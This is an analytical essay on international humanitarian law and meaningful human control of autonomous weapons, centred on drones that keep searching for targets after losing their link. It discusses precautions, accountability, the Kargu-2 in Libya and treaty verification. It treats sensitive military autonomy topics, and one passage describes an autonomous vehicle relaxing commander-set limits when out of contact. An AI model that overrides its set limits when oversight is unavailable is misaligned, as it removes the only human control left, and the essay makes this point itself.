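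Countries disagree about how sure an attacker has to be that a target is lawful. Norway's manual requires it to be more likely than not, while the French and Spanish manuals refer to reasonable certainty. In the earlier example of a drone that loses sight of a truck, the drone's chance of picking the right truck was 60% after one minute and 4% after five. If all the lookalikes were civilian, an attack after one minute would meet Norway's standard but probably not France's, and an attack after five minutes would meet neither. Sari thinks a fixed threshold is a mistake, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and the danger of getting it wrong. But a drone without a link needs some threshold in its software, and a person has to choose it before anyone knows what the advantage and danger will be.

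A lost link makes the duty to cancel an attack even harder to fulfil. Suppose the example drone loses contact at 2.10 and starts searching a supply road. At 2.15 headquarters learns that buses full of refugees have turned onto that road. The operator could call the drone back if the link were working, but without it nobody can stop the attack, even if everyone at headquarters knows that it has become unlawful.

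### Does "feasible" excuse a weapon that nobody can recall?

Precautions are feasible if they are practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The operator can do nothing at 2.15, so failing to recall the drone arguably breaks no duty. But someone chose a drone with that fallback earlier in the day, when other choices were possible.

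The ICRC argues that an army cannot justify skipping a precaution by pointing to its use of an autonomous weapon if another weapon would have allowed that precaution. If a weapon that people could stop was available and would have reduced the harm to civilians, the law may require the army to use it. On this view, an army that makes it impossible to cancel an attack cannot use that as an excuse for failing to cancel it.

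The ICRC is right about this, though its argument has limits. Armies lawfully use artillery shells every day, and nobody can recall those either. A shell lands within a minute or two, however, while a drone that searches for an hour leaves far more time for the situation on the ground to change. Jamming may also leave the commander with no better weapon, if it stops every drone that needs an operator from reaching the road. The ICRC says only that the rules "may" require a different weapon.

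The excuse that nothing else was possible is weakest when the safer alternative is another setting on the same drone. Before take-off, the operator could set it to continue to an approved target and otherwise disarm, so the commander could not claim to have had no alternative. The commander might object that the enemy's trucks would then get through, and the definition of "feasible" allows for military considerations. But the commander would still have to weigh the advantage of stopping the trucks against the danger to everyone else on the road.

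For weapons that people cannot monitor and switch off in time, the ICRC wants an effective way for the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself, plus a backup. It warns that such features do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions. For example, a timer that ends the drone's search at 2.20 would not prevent it from hitting a bus at 2.16.

These duties are much easier to meet when the link works and the task is narrow, as with the counter-rocket gun. The speaker at the ICRC meeting said the commander decides when to activate the gun, watches it operate and can switch it off at any time. Its rounds self-destruct if they miss.

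### Must people make every legal judgement before activation?

If a weapon chooses the particular target, it isn't obvious who can verify that target, or when. The ICRC and Aurel Sari give conflicting answers.

The ICRC holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that decision to a machine. An active autonomous weapon can strike without further human intervention, so people must make the legal judgements before activating it. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation. At that moment, the user must be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful, anywhere in the weapon's area and at any time while it is active, allowing for changes the user could reasonably foresee.

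Nobody could make such a sweeping judgement about a busy city, so the ICRC wants tight limits on the area, the duration and the number of strikes. It also wants these weapons used only where there are no civilians and only against objects that are military by nature.

Sari replies that Article 57 requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which means particular objects. An operator who launches a Harpy without knowing where any radar is has no particular radar to verify. The machine therefore has to carry out part of the duty after activation. The same applies to proportionality, the comparison of civilian harm with military advantage, because nobody can estimate the harm around a target without knowing where the target is.

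Sari's best argument, which he also makes in his article for the Lieber Institute, uses the ICRC's own paper against it. The ICRC insists that attackers update their information until the launch and, where feasible, during the attack, and that advance instructions are not enough. If the attack begins at activation, something has to keep collecting and assessing information afterwards, and in a weapon that selects its own targets, the machine does this. Sari adds that if only people could verify a target, and they could not finish doing so before activation, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not, since it wants to prohibit only some of these weapons.

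A good reply can be drawn from the ICRC's paper. A person can judge every member of a class without examining each one. A commander who has established that nothing else in a stretch of sea sounds like an enemy submarine has already judged every strike the weapon could make there. The weapon still has to match a sound to a profile, but the ICRC allows machines to perform technical tasks as long as people judge whether the machines do them well enough. The ICRC contrasts a submarine's signature, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with the shape of a utility truck, which might also match a truck carrying fleeing civilians.

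Sari would answer that matching is part of verification, and this seems correct as a reading of Article 57, which does not require a person to perform every step. But the ICRC has the better practical rule for places where a match proves little. The ICRC would forbid the launch if civilian trucks could trigger a strike, while Sari would allow it if the machine could distinguish them from military targets reliably enough. Sari also accepts that current systems cannot make the judgements that proportionality requires, so the two positions are closer for today's weapons than they sound.

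### When the moment of activation is unclear

A fallback mode makes the ICRC's approach harder to apply because the paper describes activation both as something a human does and as the point after which the weapon no longer needs human intervention to select and engage targets. The two usually coincide. For the example drone, the human act is the launch with the fallback enabled, but the drone still needs human approval until the link drops.

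If activation meant the loss of the link, the ICRC's rule would require a human judgement at a moment when no human was doing anything. The only workable reading is therefore that activation means the launch, which makes the operator's judgement very difficult. On a six-hour flight, a ten-minute search could begin at any time, or never. A road that is empty at dawn may be full of commuters by eight, and an enemy with a jammer may decide when the search begins.

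While the link works, the operator can reduce the problem by switching the fallback off whenever civilians appear. A stricter design would make the permission lapse unless the operator renewed it every ten minutes. The drone's last possible strike, at the end of a ten-minute search, would then be based on a judgement at most 20 minutes old, instead of one that might be six hours old. Each renewal would become the last human act before a possible attack, so the moment of activation would move later in the flight. This would help only if the operator looked at the road before each renewal.

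The timing matters less under Sari's approach, because the remaining duties arise when the drone finds a particular vehicle. He suggests three ways to meet them: return the decision to a person, let the machine make it, or program the machine to break off when an attack would raise a legal question it cannot handle. If the link is lost, the drone cannot return the decision to a person. Current systems cannot make the decision themselves when proportionality is at issue, so in those cases the drone would have to break off.

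Sari acknowledges that this would make such weapons much less useful, since they would have to break off when civilian property was at risk as well as when civilians were. On an ordinary road, a single parked car might be enough to require the drone to break off, and the drone would have to detect the car. Both approaches make it hard to justify letting the example drone hunt vehicles on a public road without a link, though both could allow a search for warships in an empty stretch of sea. The jet that attacks military radars after its pilot faints is an intermediate case, because its targets are military by nature but may have houses next to them.

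### Weapons that had to become harmless

In 1907, governments agreed on rules for weapons that remain dangerous after their users lose control of them. Hague Convention VIII covers torpedoes and naval mines that explode on contact. The ICRC points out that some of the convention's rules require mines to be designed to become harmless once the user has lost control. Later treaties took a similar approach to landmines.

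| Weapon | When it has to become harmless |
|---|---|
| Drifting contact mine (1907) | Within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it |
| Anchored contact mine (1907) | As soon as it breaks loose from its mooring |
| Torpedo (1907) | When it has missed its mark |
| Anti-personnel mine scattered by aircraft or artillery (1996) | At least 90% must self-destruct within 30 days, and at most 1 in 1,000 may still work after 120 days |
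| Other mines scattered in this way (1996) | Where feasible, when the mine no longer serves its military purpose |

The rule for anchored mines is the closest legal parallel to a lost link. Negotiators required these mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, even though a loose mine might still sink an enemy ship. A mooring keeps a mine where someone decided to put it, and once the cable snaps, that decision no longer determines which ship the mine will hit. A drone that disarms when it loses its signal follows the same principle.

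The torpedo rule suits a drone that continues to a target someone has chosen. If the drone can't find that target, it has in effect missed, and should become harmless instead of looking for another. It is less clear when a Mark 48 torpedo has missed, because it can turn and attack again. Another pass at the same ship seems part of the same attack, but a new search that ends with a different ship is harder to reconcile with the rule.

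The one-hour limit for drifting mines would be far too long for a drone. A mine drifting at one knot travels less than 2 kilometres in an hour, while a drone flying at 30 metres a second travels 108 kilometres. A modern version of the rule would have to limit distance as well as time.

The 1996 landmine rules, in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, also require a backup. If 100 of 1,000 scattered anti-personnel mines fail to destroy themselves, a second mechanism, such as a battery that runs down, must disable at least 99 of them. The ICRC borrows this arrangement for autonomous weapons, and it would suit drones well because a drone that has lost its link may have other faults too.

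But a self-destruct mechanism limits only how long a weapon is dangerous. Until it triggers, a mine still cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. In 1997 most states decided that such limits were not enough and banned anti-personnel mines, while anti-vehicle mines remained legal. The ICRC draws on this history in proposing to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict those that target objects. None of these treaties binds the makers of an ordinary attack drone, but governments have repeatedly accepted that a weapon should stop being dangerous soon after people lose control of it.

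### Who answers for a strike in a fallback mode?

Suppose the example drone loses its link, finds a civilian van that matches its target profile and destroys it. Governments broadly agree that the drone itself can't be held responsible. A June 2026 draft of the Geneva text, which Sari quotes, stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed the same principle in an earlier draft. The principle doesn't determine which person should be held responsible for the strike.

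The commander who authorised the fallback is usually the best candidate to be held responsible for the attack, because the last human decision about it was to let the drone search that area under those conditions. In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon against a type of military vehicle is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The commander can't simply blame the enemy's jammer, because the ICRC expects users to understand how a weapon reacts to countermeasures before they use it.

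The operator's share of the duty to take precautions depends on how much choice the operator had. Sari cites the British manual, under which the duty can fall on anyone from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier, as long as that person has some discretion over how to carry out the attack. An operator who marked out the search area, or who saw civilian traffic and left the fallback on, had discretion. The operator had very little if the unit had fixed the settings and the operator never learned that the drone could search by itself.

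Designers influence every strike by writing the software and often by deciding how closely an object must match a target profile. Schmitt and Thurnher observe that even a fully autonomous weapon depends on humans, because a designer or operator must set its parameters and an operator must decide to use it. But Article 57 applies to those who plan or decide upon an attack, and an engineer who finished work three years earlier did neither. If the drone searched for targets although its crew had disabled that mode, the maker might owe compensation under a contract or product liability law. Officials would also have to explain their review of the drone.

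Convicting anyone of a war crime would be much harder. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and a commander who wrongly believed the road was empty had neither. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates, but a drone can't commit a crime. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own decision was criminal, for example by proving that the commander knew buses used the road and enabled the search anyway.

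The state is easier to hold responsible than an individual, because it answers for the conduct of its armed forces and victims don't have to identify who was guilty. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the government experts affirmed in 2022 that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including those involving these weapons.

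Even so, a legal claim requires that the strike was wrongful. Article 57 requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and an attacker who takes them can still hit the wrong target. If reviewers tested lost-link mode, the commander had good reason to think the road was closed to civilians, and the operator set a short time limit, destroying the van may have been a lawful mistake. The family of the people inside might then have no legal claim against anyone, just as they might have none if a human pilot had taken the same care and made the same mistake.

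## Can people keep meaningful control over a mode that is rarely used?

A commander can obey the law of war and still have little influence over what a drone hits. Supporters of meaningful human control want to prevent this, but they disagree about what people must do and when. On most of their accounts, people can keep control over a rarely used mode only if they confine it to places where almost nothing except a legitimate target could trigger an attack. The example drone's search of a public road is far from meeting that condition.

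### What people have to do

Campaigners set the strictest standards, two of which Horowitz and Scharre (2015) quote in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. Article 36, a British group that shares its name with the treaty rule on weapons reviews, proposed in 2013 that every attack should require a positive action by a person who has adequate information about the target area. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) asked in 2014 for enough time to deliberate and a way to abort the attack quickly. Veto mode fails the first standard because the drone attacks when the operator does nothing. Lost-link mode fails the second because nobody can call the drone back.

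Horowitz and Scharre started instead from how armed forces use weapons now. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, yet few people would say that the pilot lacks control. They contrast this with someone who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a bulb lights up, knowing nothing about the attack. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that operators need to make conscious decisions with enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, and that good design, testing and training have to support them. They do not require that operators be able to abort an attack, since a trained crew can control a missile it cannot recall if it knows how the missile will behave.

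On this account, an operator could control lost-link mode by knowing enough at launch to judge any attack the drone might make. A pilot who falls unconscious in flight can't make a conscious decision about an attack, but may have made the required decision before take-off.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory in the philosophy of moral responsibility. On this theory, people control an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces may lack this control, because they can see every reason to help a stranger in the street and still be unable to go outside. The paper applies the theory to people and machines working together, and sets two conditions for meaningful human control.

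They call the first one tracking. The combined system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the relevant facts, so that it would have behaved differently if those had been different. They illustrate a failure of tracking with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves had snow behind them, and a husky in the snow would have fooled it.

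The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and to understand that others may hold them responsible for it.

In veto mode, much of the system's response to reasons comes from the operator, who may notice that a truck has stopped outside a clinic. When the link drops, the less perceptive software has to notice such things on its own. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper about software agents rather than weapons, describes a similar failure, in which a system follows its immediate instructions perfectly but not the deeper reasons for them. A drone that destroys a truck full of fleeing families may likewise have matched the truck to its target profile without any error.

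Tracing works better for an operator who passes out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a drunk driver, who is unfit to control the car when it crashes but is responsible for having chosen to drink. If someone secretly drugged the driver, that person is responsible. Similarly, a pilot who switched on radar-hunting software, knowing what it did, would answer for what it hit after the pilot fainted. If nobody had told the pilot about the software, the people who installed it would answer for what it hit.

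Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, give people three roles. They must stop failures that would cause unlawful harm, they must be accountable for what the weapon does, and they must ensure that a moral agent, not a machine, decides to harm someone. Amoroso and Tamburrini think that any single standard for all weapons will be too loose for some and too strict for others. Their earlier report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, sets out five levels:

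1. a person selects the target and starts the attack;
2. software suggests targets and a person chooses among them;
3. software selects a target and a person must approve it;
4. software selects and engages targets, and a person can veto;
5. software does both alone, within goals that people set beforehand.

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default, and governments would have to agree internationally on every exception. In the later paper, level 4 is acceptable only for weapons that defend against objects, such as incoming rockets. Level 5 is incompatible with meaningful control, except in one very narrow case.

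The example drone's approval mode is at level 2, as long as the operator really chooses among the marked vehicles. Veto mode is at level 4 and would not qualify for the exception, because the drone targets vehicles. Lost-link mode is at level 5. A treaty on these lines would therefore forbid both veto mode and lost-link mode. If the supervisor fell asleep in veto mode, the drone would go from level 4 to level 5 even though nobody had changed its mode.

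Hepworth and colleagues, who prefer "command" to "control", would ask whether the machine stays within its commander's intent. They see a lost link as something to plan for, and control that depends on a continuous connection as a weakness an enemy can exploit.

| Account | Veto mode | Lost link, searching an area | Operator unconscious in veto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (the group) and ICRAC | Fails, because silence starts the attack | Fails | Fails |
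| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes with an informed, trained operator | Passes if the operator knew enough at launch | Depends on what the operator knew and decided earlier |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Passes if the operator would notice what matters in time | Fails unless the software would notice it | Fails unless the software would notice it |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fails, because the drone is not a defensive weapon | Fails unless the space and time are tiny | Fails unless the space and time are tiny |
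| Hepworth and colleagues | Passes | Passes within the commander's intent | Depends on whether the intent still fits and who takes over |

### "It hardly ever happens"

Enemy jamming could make lost-link mode common, even if the drone's makers think the mode matters little because the drone almost always has a link. Suppose the drone loses its link on 2% of flights in trials. Over 10,000 flights, it would enter lost-link mode 200 times. If jamming then raised the rate to 60%, it would enter that mode 6,000 times over the same number of flights.

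A good record in trials would not be very reassuring either. Suppose the drone made no wrong attack in any of those 200 cases. If its true error rate were 1.5%, there would still be about a 5% chance of a perfect record:

$$(1 - 0.015)^{200} \approx 0.05$$

At that error rate, 6,000 entries into the mode would produce about 90 wrong attacks. To be equally confident that the rate was below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 entries without an error. Waiting for links to fail naturally would take 150,000 flights, so testers would have to cut the link on purpose. They would also have to jam satellite navigation, as an enemy often would.

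Crews also remain unfamiliar with a mode that is rarely used. An operator who has flown the drone 20 times has a two in three chance of never having seen lost-link mode. This is a problem for any account of meaningful control that relies on operators' training or understanding.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) calls human control of a system meaningful if a person keeps the "ability to understand and shape its outcomes". DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks people can exercise this control as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and that less involvement in one role requires more in another. When a drone loses its link, nobody is operating or supervising it, so all the control has to come from design and testing. This is a particular problem for DiNapoli's view because a mode that people expect to use rarely is likely to be the one they have tested least.

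The makers have a point about total harm. If 2% of flights lose their links and 1.5% of those make a wrong attack, 10,000 flights would produce three wrong attacks. If tired operators in approval mode made a wrong attack on one flight in 1,000, they would cause about ten over the remaining 9,800. A force with limited time might sensibly deal with its tired operators first. But this argument is about priorities, and it holds only while links seldom fail. A commander who relies on it could order that permission to use lost-link mode lapses if more than, say, 5% of flights on that front lose their links.

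### How narrow must the limits be?

A better defence is that setting a mode in advance is itself a form of control. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, takes this view in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He argues that once a person has deliberately started a lawful attack, the weapon may complete the remaining steps alone within the legal, spatial and time limits that people have authorised.

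A very good example in Work's history of American weapons is the CAPTOR, a torpedo in a capsule anchored to the deep ocean floor, which the US Navy fielded in 1979. It listened for submarines, ignored ships on the surface, and released the torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. Nobody needed to watch it, but there was nothing civilian at that depth for it to hit, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. The American directive doesn't cover mines, but the CAPTOR did select and engage its own targets, and the people who placed it had already settled almost everything that mattered about those targets.

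LOCAAS, a loitering weapon that the US Air Force cancelled, shows where control through settings chosen in advance stops working. It could fly up to 70 miles and then search a box of 62 square miles for missile launchers. According to Work, it passed its tests, but defence leaders worried that the risk of hitting the wrong target grew with the area and duration of the search. A data link would have let a person check on the weapon, but it would have raised the cost and given the enemy something to attack.

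A simple calculation helps to compare such cases. Call a civilian vehicle a lookalike if the software can't tell it from a target. The average number of lookalikes that a search could come across is

$$N = n + ft$$

where $n$ is the average number in the area when the search begins, $f$ is the number that arrive each minute, and $t$ is the length of the search in minutes. If they turn up at random, the chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-N}$. The figures below are illustrative. They assume one lookalike per 10 square kilometres in open country, and one every two minutes on the road, each of which takes 30 seconds to drive through the area.

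| Search | Average number of lookalikes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 160 sq km of open country (about the size of the LOCAAS box) | 16 | almost 100% |
| 300 metres of road for 10 minutes | 5.25 | 99% |
| The same road for 20 seconds | 0.42 | 34% |
| The same road for 20 seconds, just after the operator has seen that it is clear | 0.17 | 15% |
| Deep water, for submarines only | close to 0 | close to 0% |

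These figures give an idea of how much the operator has left to luck. They are not the chances of a wrong attack, because the drone might find a real target before it came across a lookalike. On the road, a small area helps little without a short time limit, because new vehicles keep arriving. In deep water, the CAPTOR could wait for months because its target profile and location excluded almost everything except real targets. The limits on target, area and time don't all have to be tight, as long as together they bring the number of lookalikes close to zero and the operator has good reason to believe they do.

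Amoroso and Tamburrini argue more strictly that limits set in advance ("boxed autonomy") are enough only if they restrict space and time so tightly that the choice of target can be reliably traced to a person. A salvo of missiles fired at a particular line of tanks meets this condition, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that the British Brimstone missile meets it when searching a box for targets, though they call the case borderline. Because the Brimstone can't loiter, its operator has to be convinced that there are targets in the box, but the missile still picks which objects to hit. They also report that an earlier version, which could only search, was incompatible with British rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force urgently had the missile modified so that a person could pick the target with a laser.

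For vehicles on land, their condition seems about right. On the road in the table, even a 20-second search straight after a careful look has about a one in seven chance of meeting a lookalike. To lower that chance, an operator would have to shrink the search until it covered one truck for a few seconds, which amounts to choosing the truck. For the CAPTOR, a short time limit would have added very little.

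Limits work only if the machine keeps to them. Hepworth and colleagues describe a fictional uncrewed vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. Its commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the journey. When a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%, the vehicle sends a message, detects that the message hasn't got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour partway through. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative a good subordinate shows, and for an ambulance they may be right, since waiting could have killed the soldier.

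Letting a machine relax its limits when it can't reach anyone would be a bad model for a weapon. When the link is down, those limits are the only human control left, so a weapon that may relax them is under no human control. If the example drone extended its ten-minute search by four minutes, nobody would have authorized an attack in that time. The commander could approve the vehicle's detour while it was still on the road, but approving a strike afterward wouldn't help the people in the truck that was hit.

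### A veto that nobody uses

Some defenders of supervised weapons argue that the power to intervene is enough, even if no one ever uses it. The tracking condition gives them some support, because it concerns how the system would behave if the facts were different. So a supervisor who has not stopped a single attack in ten years may still have real control, provided they would have noticed a drone about to hit a clinic and stopped it in time. A unit could test this by adding unannounced simulated mistakes to its exercises. The veto is worth a lot if the operator stops 45 out of 50, but very little if the operator stops only 3.

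Amoroso and Tamburrini expect many vetoes to become nominal as weapons get faster. They also warn that automation bias is worse when a person's only job is to override decisions a machine has already made.

DiNapoli is less worried, arguing that a person who oversees a swarm of drones may be unable to follow each one but can correct the swarm once reports show that some have acted against orders. DiNapoli compares this to someone making popcorn, who can't control each kernel but can stop the microwave when the popcorn starts to burn. This describes control over a system well enough, but it is much less reassuring about control over attacks, because the supervisor learns that something is wrong only after the swarm has hit someone.

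An unused veto counts as control only while the equipment works and the operator is able to use it in time. Once the link fails or the operator passes out, nobody can use the veto, so neither side's argument helps.

Not everyone agrees that every weapon must let a person intervene. DiNapoli compares definitions of meaningful human control from ICRAC, CNAS, the group Article 36 and the ICRC, and finds that all except CNAS's require an ability to intervene. DiNapoli rejects this requirement as too narrow and out of line with what states do. Work gives a practical reason against it. One American bomb releases 40 small munitions that each pick out an armoured vehicle within seconds, so supervising them would take 40 people, one for each munition. Work fears that commanders faced with such a rule would use cruder weapons and kill more civilians.

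That argument is convincing for a weapon that searches for a few seconds over one group of tanks, but not for one that searches a road for an hour. The longer a weapon can keep choosing targets after the last human decision, and the more people who might wander into its way, the more important it is that someone can intervene. A lost-link mode in which nobody can intervene should therefore be very short or operate somewhere with very few people.

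### Each attack, or the whole chain of command?

These disputes are about the stage at which people must exercise control. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) contrasts the scholars Roff and Moyes, who base meaningful control on a person's deliberate judgement about each engagement, with Ekelhof, who finds control spread over the whole process of choosing and attacking targets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar split. Peter Asaro wants a person to decide on each attack close to the time it happens, while Roorda thinks that if a commander has properly followed NATO's targeting procedures, no one may be needed at the final stage.

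Supporters of control over each attack point out that information goes out of date, so only someone who decides shortly before the strike can know about the clinic. They also have a moral argument, which Amoroso and Tamburrini take from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. When a machine launches an attack, nobody has decided whether this particular person should live or die, and Sparrow finds that deeply disrespectful. An order to attack military trucks on a road is not a decision about whoever is in the third truck. But the same is true of much artillery fire, so the moral argument alone would count against much more than autonomous weapons.

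States and officers who look to the chain of command for control reply that the last human act may involve the least thought. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote an American delegation to the Geneva talks, which argued that an operator who only pressed a button by reflex to approve a weapon's recommendations might control every aspect of the weapon and still exercise hardly any judgement. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which is the trust people can have in how it performs. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) similarly finds that ordinary army practices, such as defining missions and rules of engagement, already give commanders an acceptable though not absolute level of meaningful control.

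A rarely used mode worsens an existing weakness in the chain of command. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know exactly what a weapon can't do but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone has done their job, but no single person has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that the tracing condition requires. This could easily happen with the example drone. The engineers who wrote its search software may know that it confuses two kinds of truck, while the officer who authorises the flight has never seen lost-link mode in action. DiNapoli acknowledges that the ICRC doubts whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control when the weapon selects and attacks targets.

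The officers are right that control doesn't have to be exercised at the moment of firing, as the CAPTOR shows. But someone in the chain of command has to know both how the mode behaves and what the weapon is likely to encounter that day. An army that relies on the chain of command could name that person for every flight, and keep the mode locked if nobody qualifies.

### Autonomous but controlled, and the reverse

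A weapon can therefore be autonomous and still under good control. The CAPTOR is one example, and the jet that shoots down an incoming missile while its pilot is unconscious is probably another. The jet is at level 5, but it acts so briefly and against such a narrow class of target that even Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception might cover it.

The reverse is also possible, and existing rules may not cover it because they focus on the weapon. According to press reports that DiNapoli cites, Israel has used a system called the Gospel to recommend targets in Gaza to human analysts. Israel's forces often ran out of good targets in earlier conflicts, but software helped them find new targets faster than they could attack them. The US Army tested similar tools in 2020, including software that recognises threats and generates their coordinates, and software that pairs targets with weapons. None of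 these tools is a weapon, so the US directive on autonomy doesn't govern them.

If a person approves each target that software recommends and a pilot then bombs it, no autonomous weapon is involved. Even so, one officer with an eight-hour shift to check the recommendations would have nearly five minutes for each of 100 targets, but only 29 seconds for each of 1,000. DiNapoli insists that such a person needs real understanding and the ability to make a decision, which is hard to have in 29 seconds.

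Meaningful human control doesn't make an attack lawful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the law of war and uses it anyway, to gain an advantage. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants and the commander understands it, even though the commander is guilty.

The Geneva description could cover the example drone for only part of a day. In the morning, the crew sends the drone over an empty stretch of sea, where it may attack only warships during the ten minutes it has no link. The description covers it, although the crew has decided nearly everything in advance. In the afternoon, the drone loses its link again and attacks an approved truck that is now parked outside a clinic. On the chair's reading, the description no longer applies, but nobody who knows about the clinic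 can stop the attack.

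## How could anyone check whether an autonomous mode exists or was used?

Two of the example drones could have the same camera, missiles and radio, and differ only in a software setting that lets one hunt for targets after its link fails. Nobody could tell them apart by looking. Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that lethal autonomy may be "just a setting" on a weapon that people otherwise control remotely. The owner could also add the mode with a software update after an inspection. If the drone then destroys a truck, the wreck looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

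Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their different warheads. Software has no physical signature of this kind, so inspectors could not check for an autonomous mode in the same way.

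### What an inspector would have to establish

To test whether a drone has an autonomous mode, an inspector could cut its link on a range, but this would show only what that drone did that day with the software it was running. To prove that the drone can't find and attack targets on its own, the inspector would have to rule out a hidden mode that needs a password or works only in certain places. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, judged this "virtually impossible" and expected governments to find the attempt far too intrusive. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that the owner could upload a different version of the software soon after the drone passed inspection.

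For a design test, contracts and training manuals can supplement the makers' specifications. An army that plans to use a mode every day has to train crews for it, and outsiders may notice the training. A mode meant for emergencies might take up only one page of a manual and be harder to notice.

To apply a use test, an inspector has to reconstruct a particular attack and establish whether a person or the drone picked the target, whether the link was working, and whether the operator could still act. The best evidence is in the drone's log and the operator's console, and the side that carried out the attack usually holds both.

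### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2020, Libya's Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

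Because of the "or", the first statement doesn't establish which kind of drone made any particular attack. The second is about the Kargu-2's ability to attack without a data link, but a drone with that ability may still have had a link. An operator might also have picked a truck as the target before the link failed, although the panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests that the drone searched for targets itself.

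The panel did not need to settle the matter. It was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, so it only had to show that the drone was in Libya and where it had come from. It listed the Kargu-2 among the military equipment that Turkey had transferred to Libya, with an identification date of 27 May 2020.

The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. Some journalists read more into the text. A press article in the ICRC's online casebook reports that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drone attacks, but in the panel's report those words seem to refer to his Pantsir air defence systems, which the previous sentence mentions.

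Turkish statements don't resolve the dispute either. STM's denial, reported in Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, is hard to reconcile with its own description of the Kargu. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed* quotes the company as saying that the drone uses machine learning "to select and engage targets". Kallenborn reports that the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 this way in Libya, but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology.

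The Kargu-2 could probably attack by itself, judging by the panel's account and the company's earlier description, but nobody has publicly shown that it did so in Libya.

### Clues from wreckage and behaviour

Investigators can learn more if they recover a drone. Kallenborn suggests looking for flight logs and video, and examining the hardware. A drone with no means of receiving commands very likely operated by itself. Kallenborn also considers the absence of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities, but this goes too far, because the CAPTOR mine was selecting submarines without one in 1979.

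Neither clue helps much with a weapon that is autonomous only some of the time. The example drone has a radio for approval mode and a chip that recognises vehicles, whether or not anyone has enabled lost-link mode.

Behaviour can provide further evidence. If drones react faster than a person could, or hundreds of them adapt together to events, a human operator is probably not controlling each one. But a human pilot could also search a road for ten minutes with a single drone, so that behaviour wouldn't show whether the drone was acting autonomously.

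This kind of investigation doesn't need the owner's cooperation, which is a great advantage during a war. Owners can still obstruct it with encryption and self-destruct mechanisms. They have an ordinary military reason to use both, since these keep the enemy from studying the drone.

### A sealed record of every attack

Gubrud and Altmann propose that, instead of trying to prove what a weapon can't do, its owner should be able to prove afterwards that a person ordered each attack. Their scheme has six steps:

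1. The operator's console saves what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also saves codes that identify the operator and the commander, who might carry them on physical keys.
2. A program turns this record into a hash, a short code that acts as a seal. Changing even one bit of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can work out the record from the hash.
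3. A "glass box", a recording device whose design is public, stores the hash with the time of the command.
4. The console sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes, while the state keeps the records.
6. If someone later questions an attack, the state hands over the record, and the inspectors check that it still produces the same hash.

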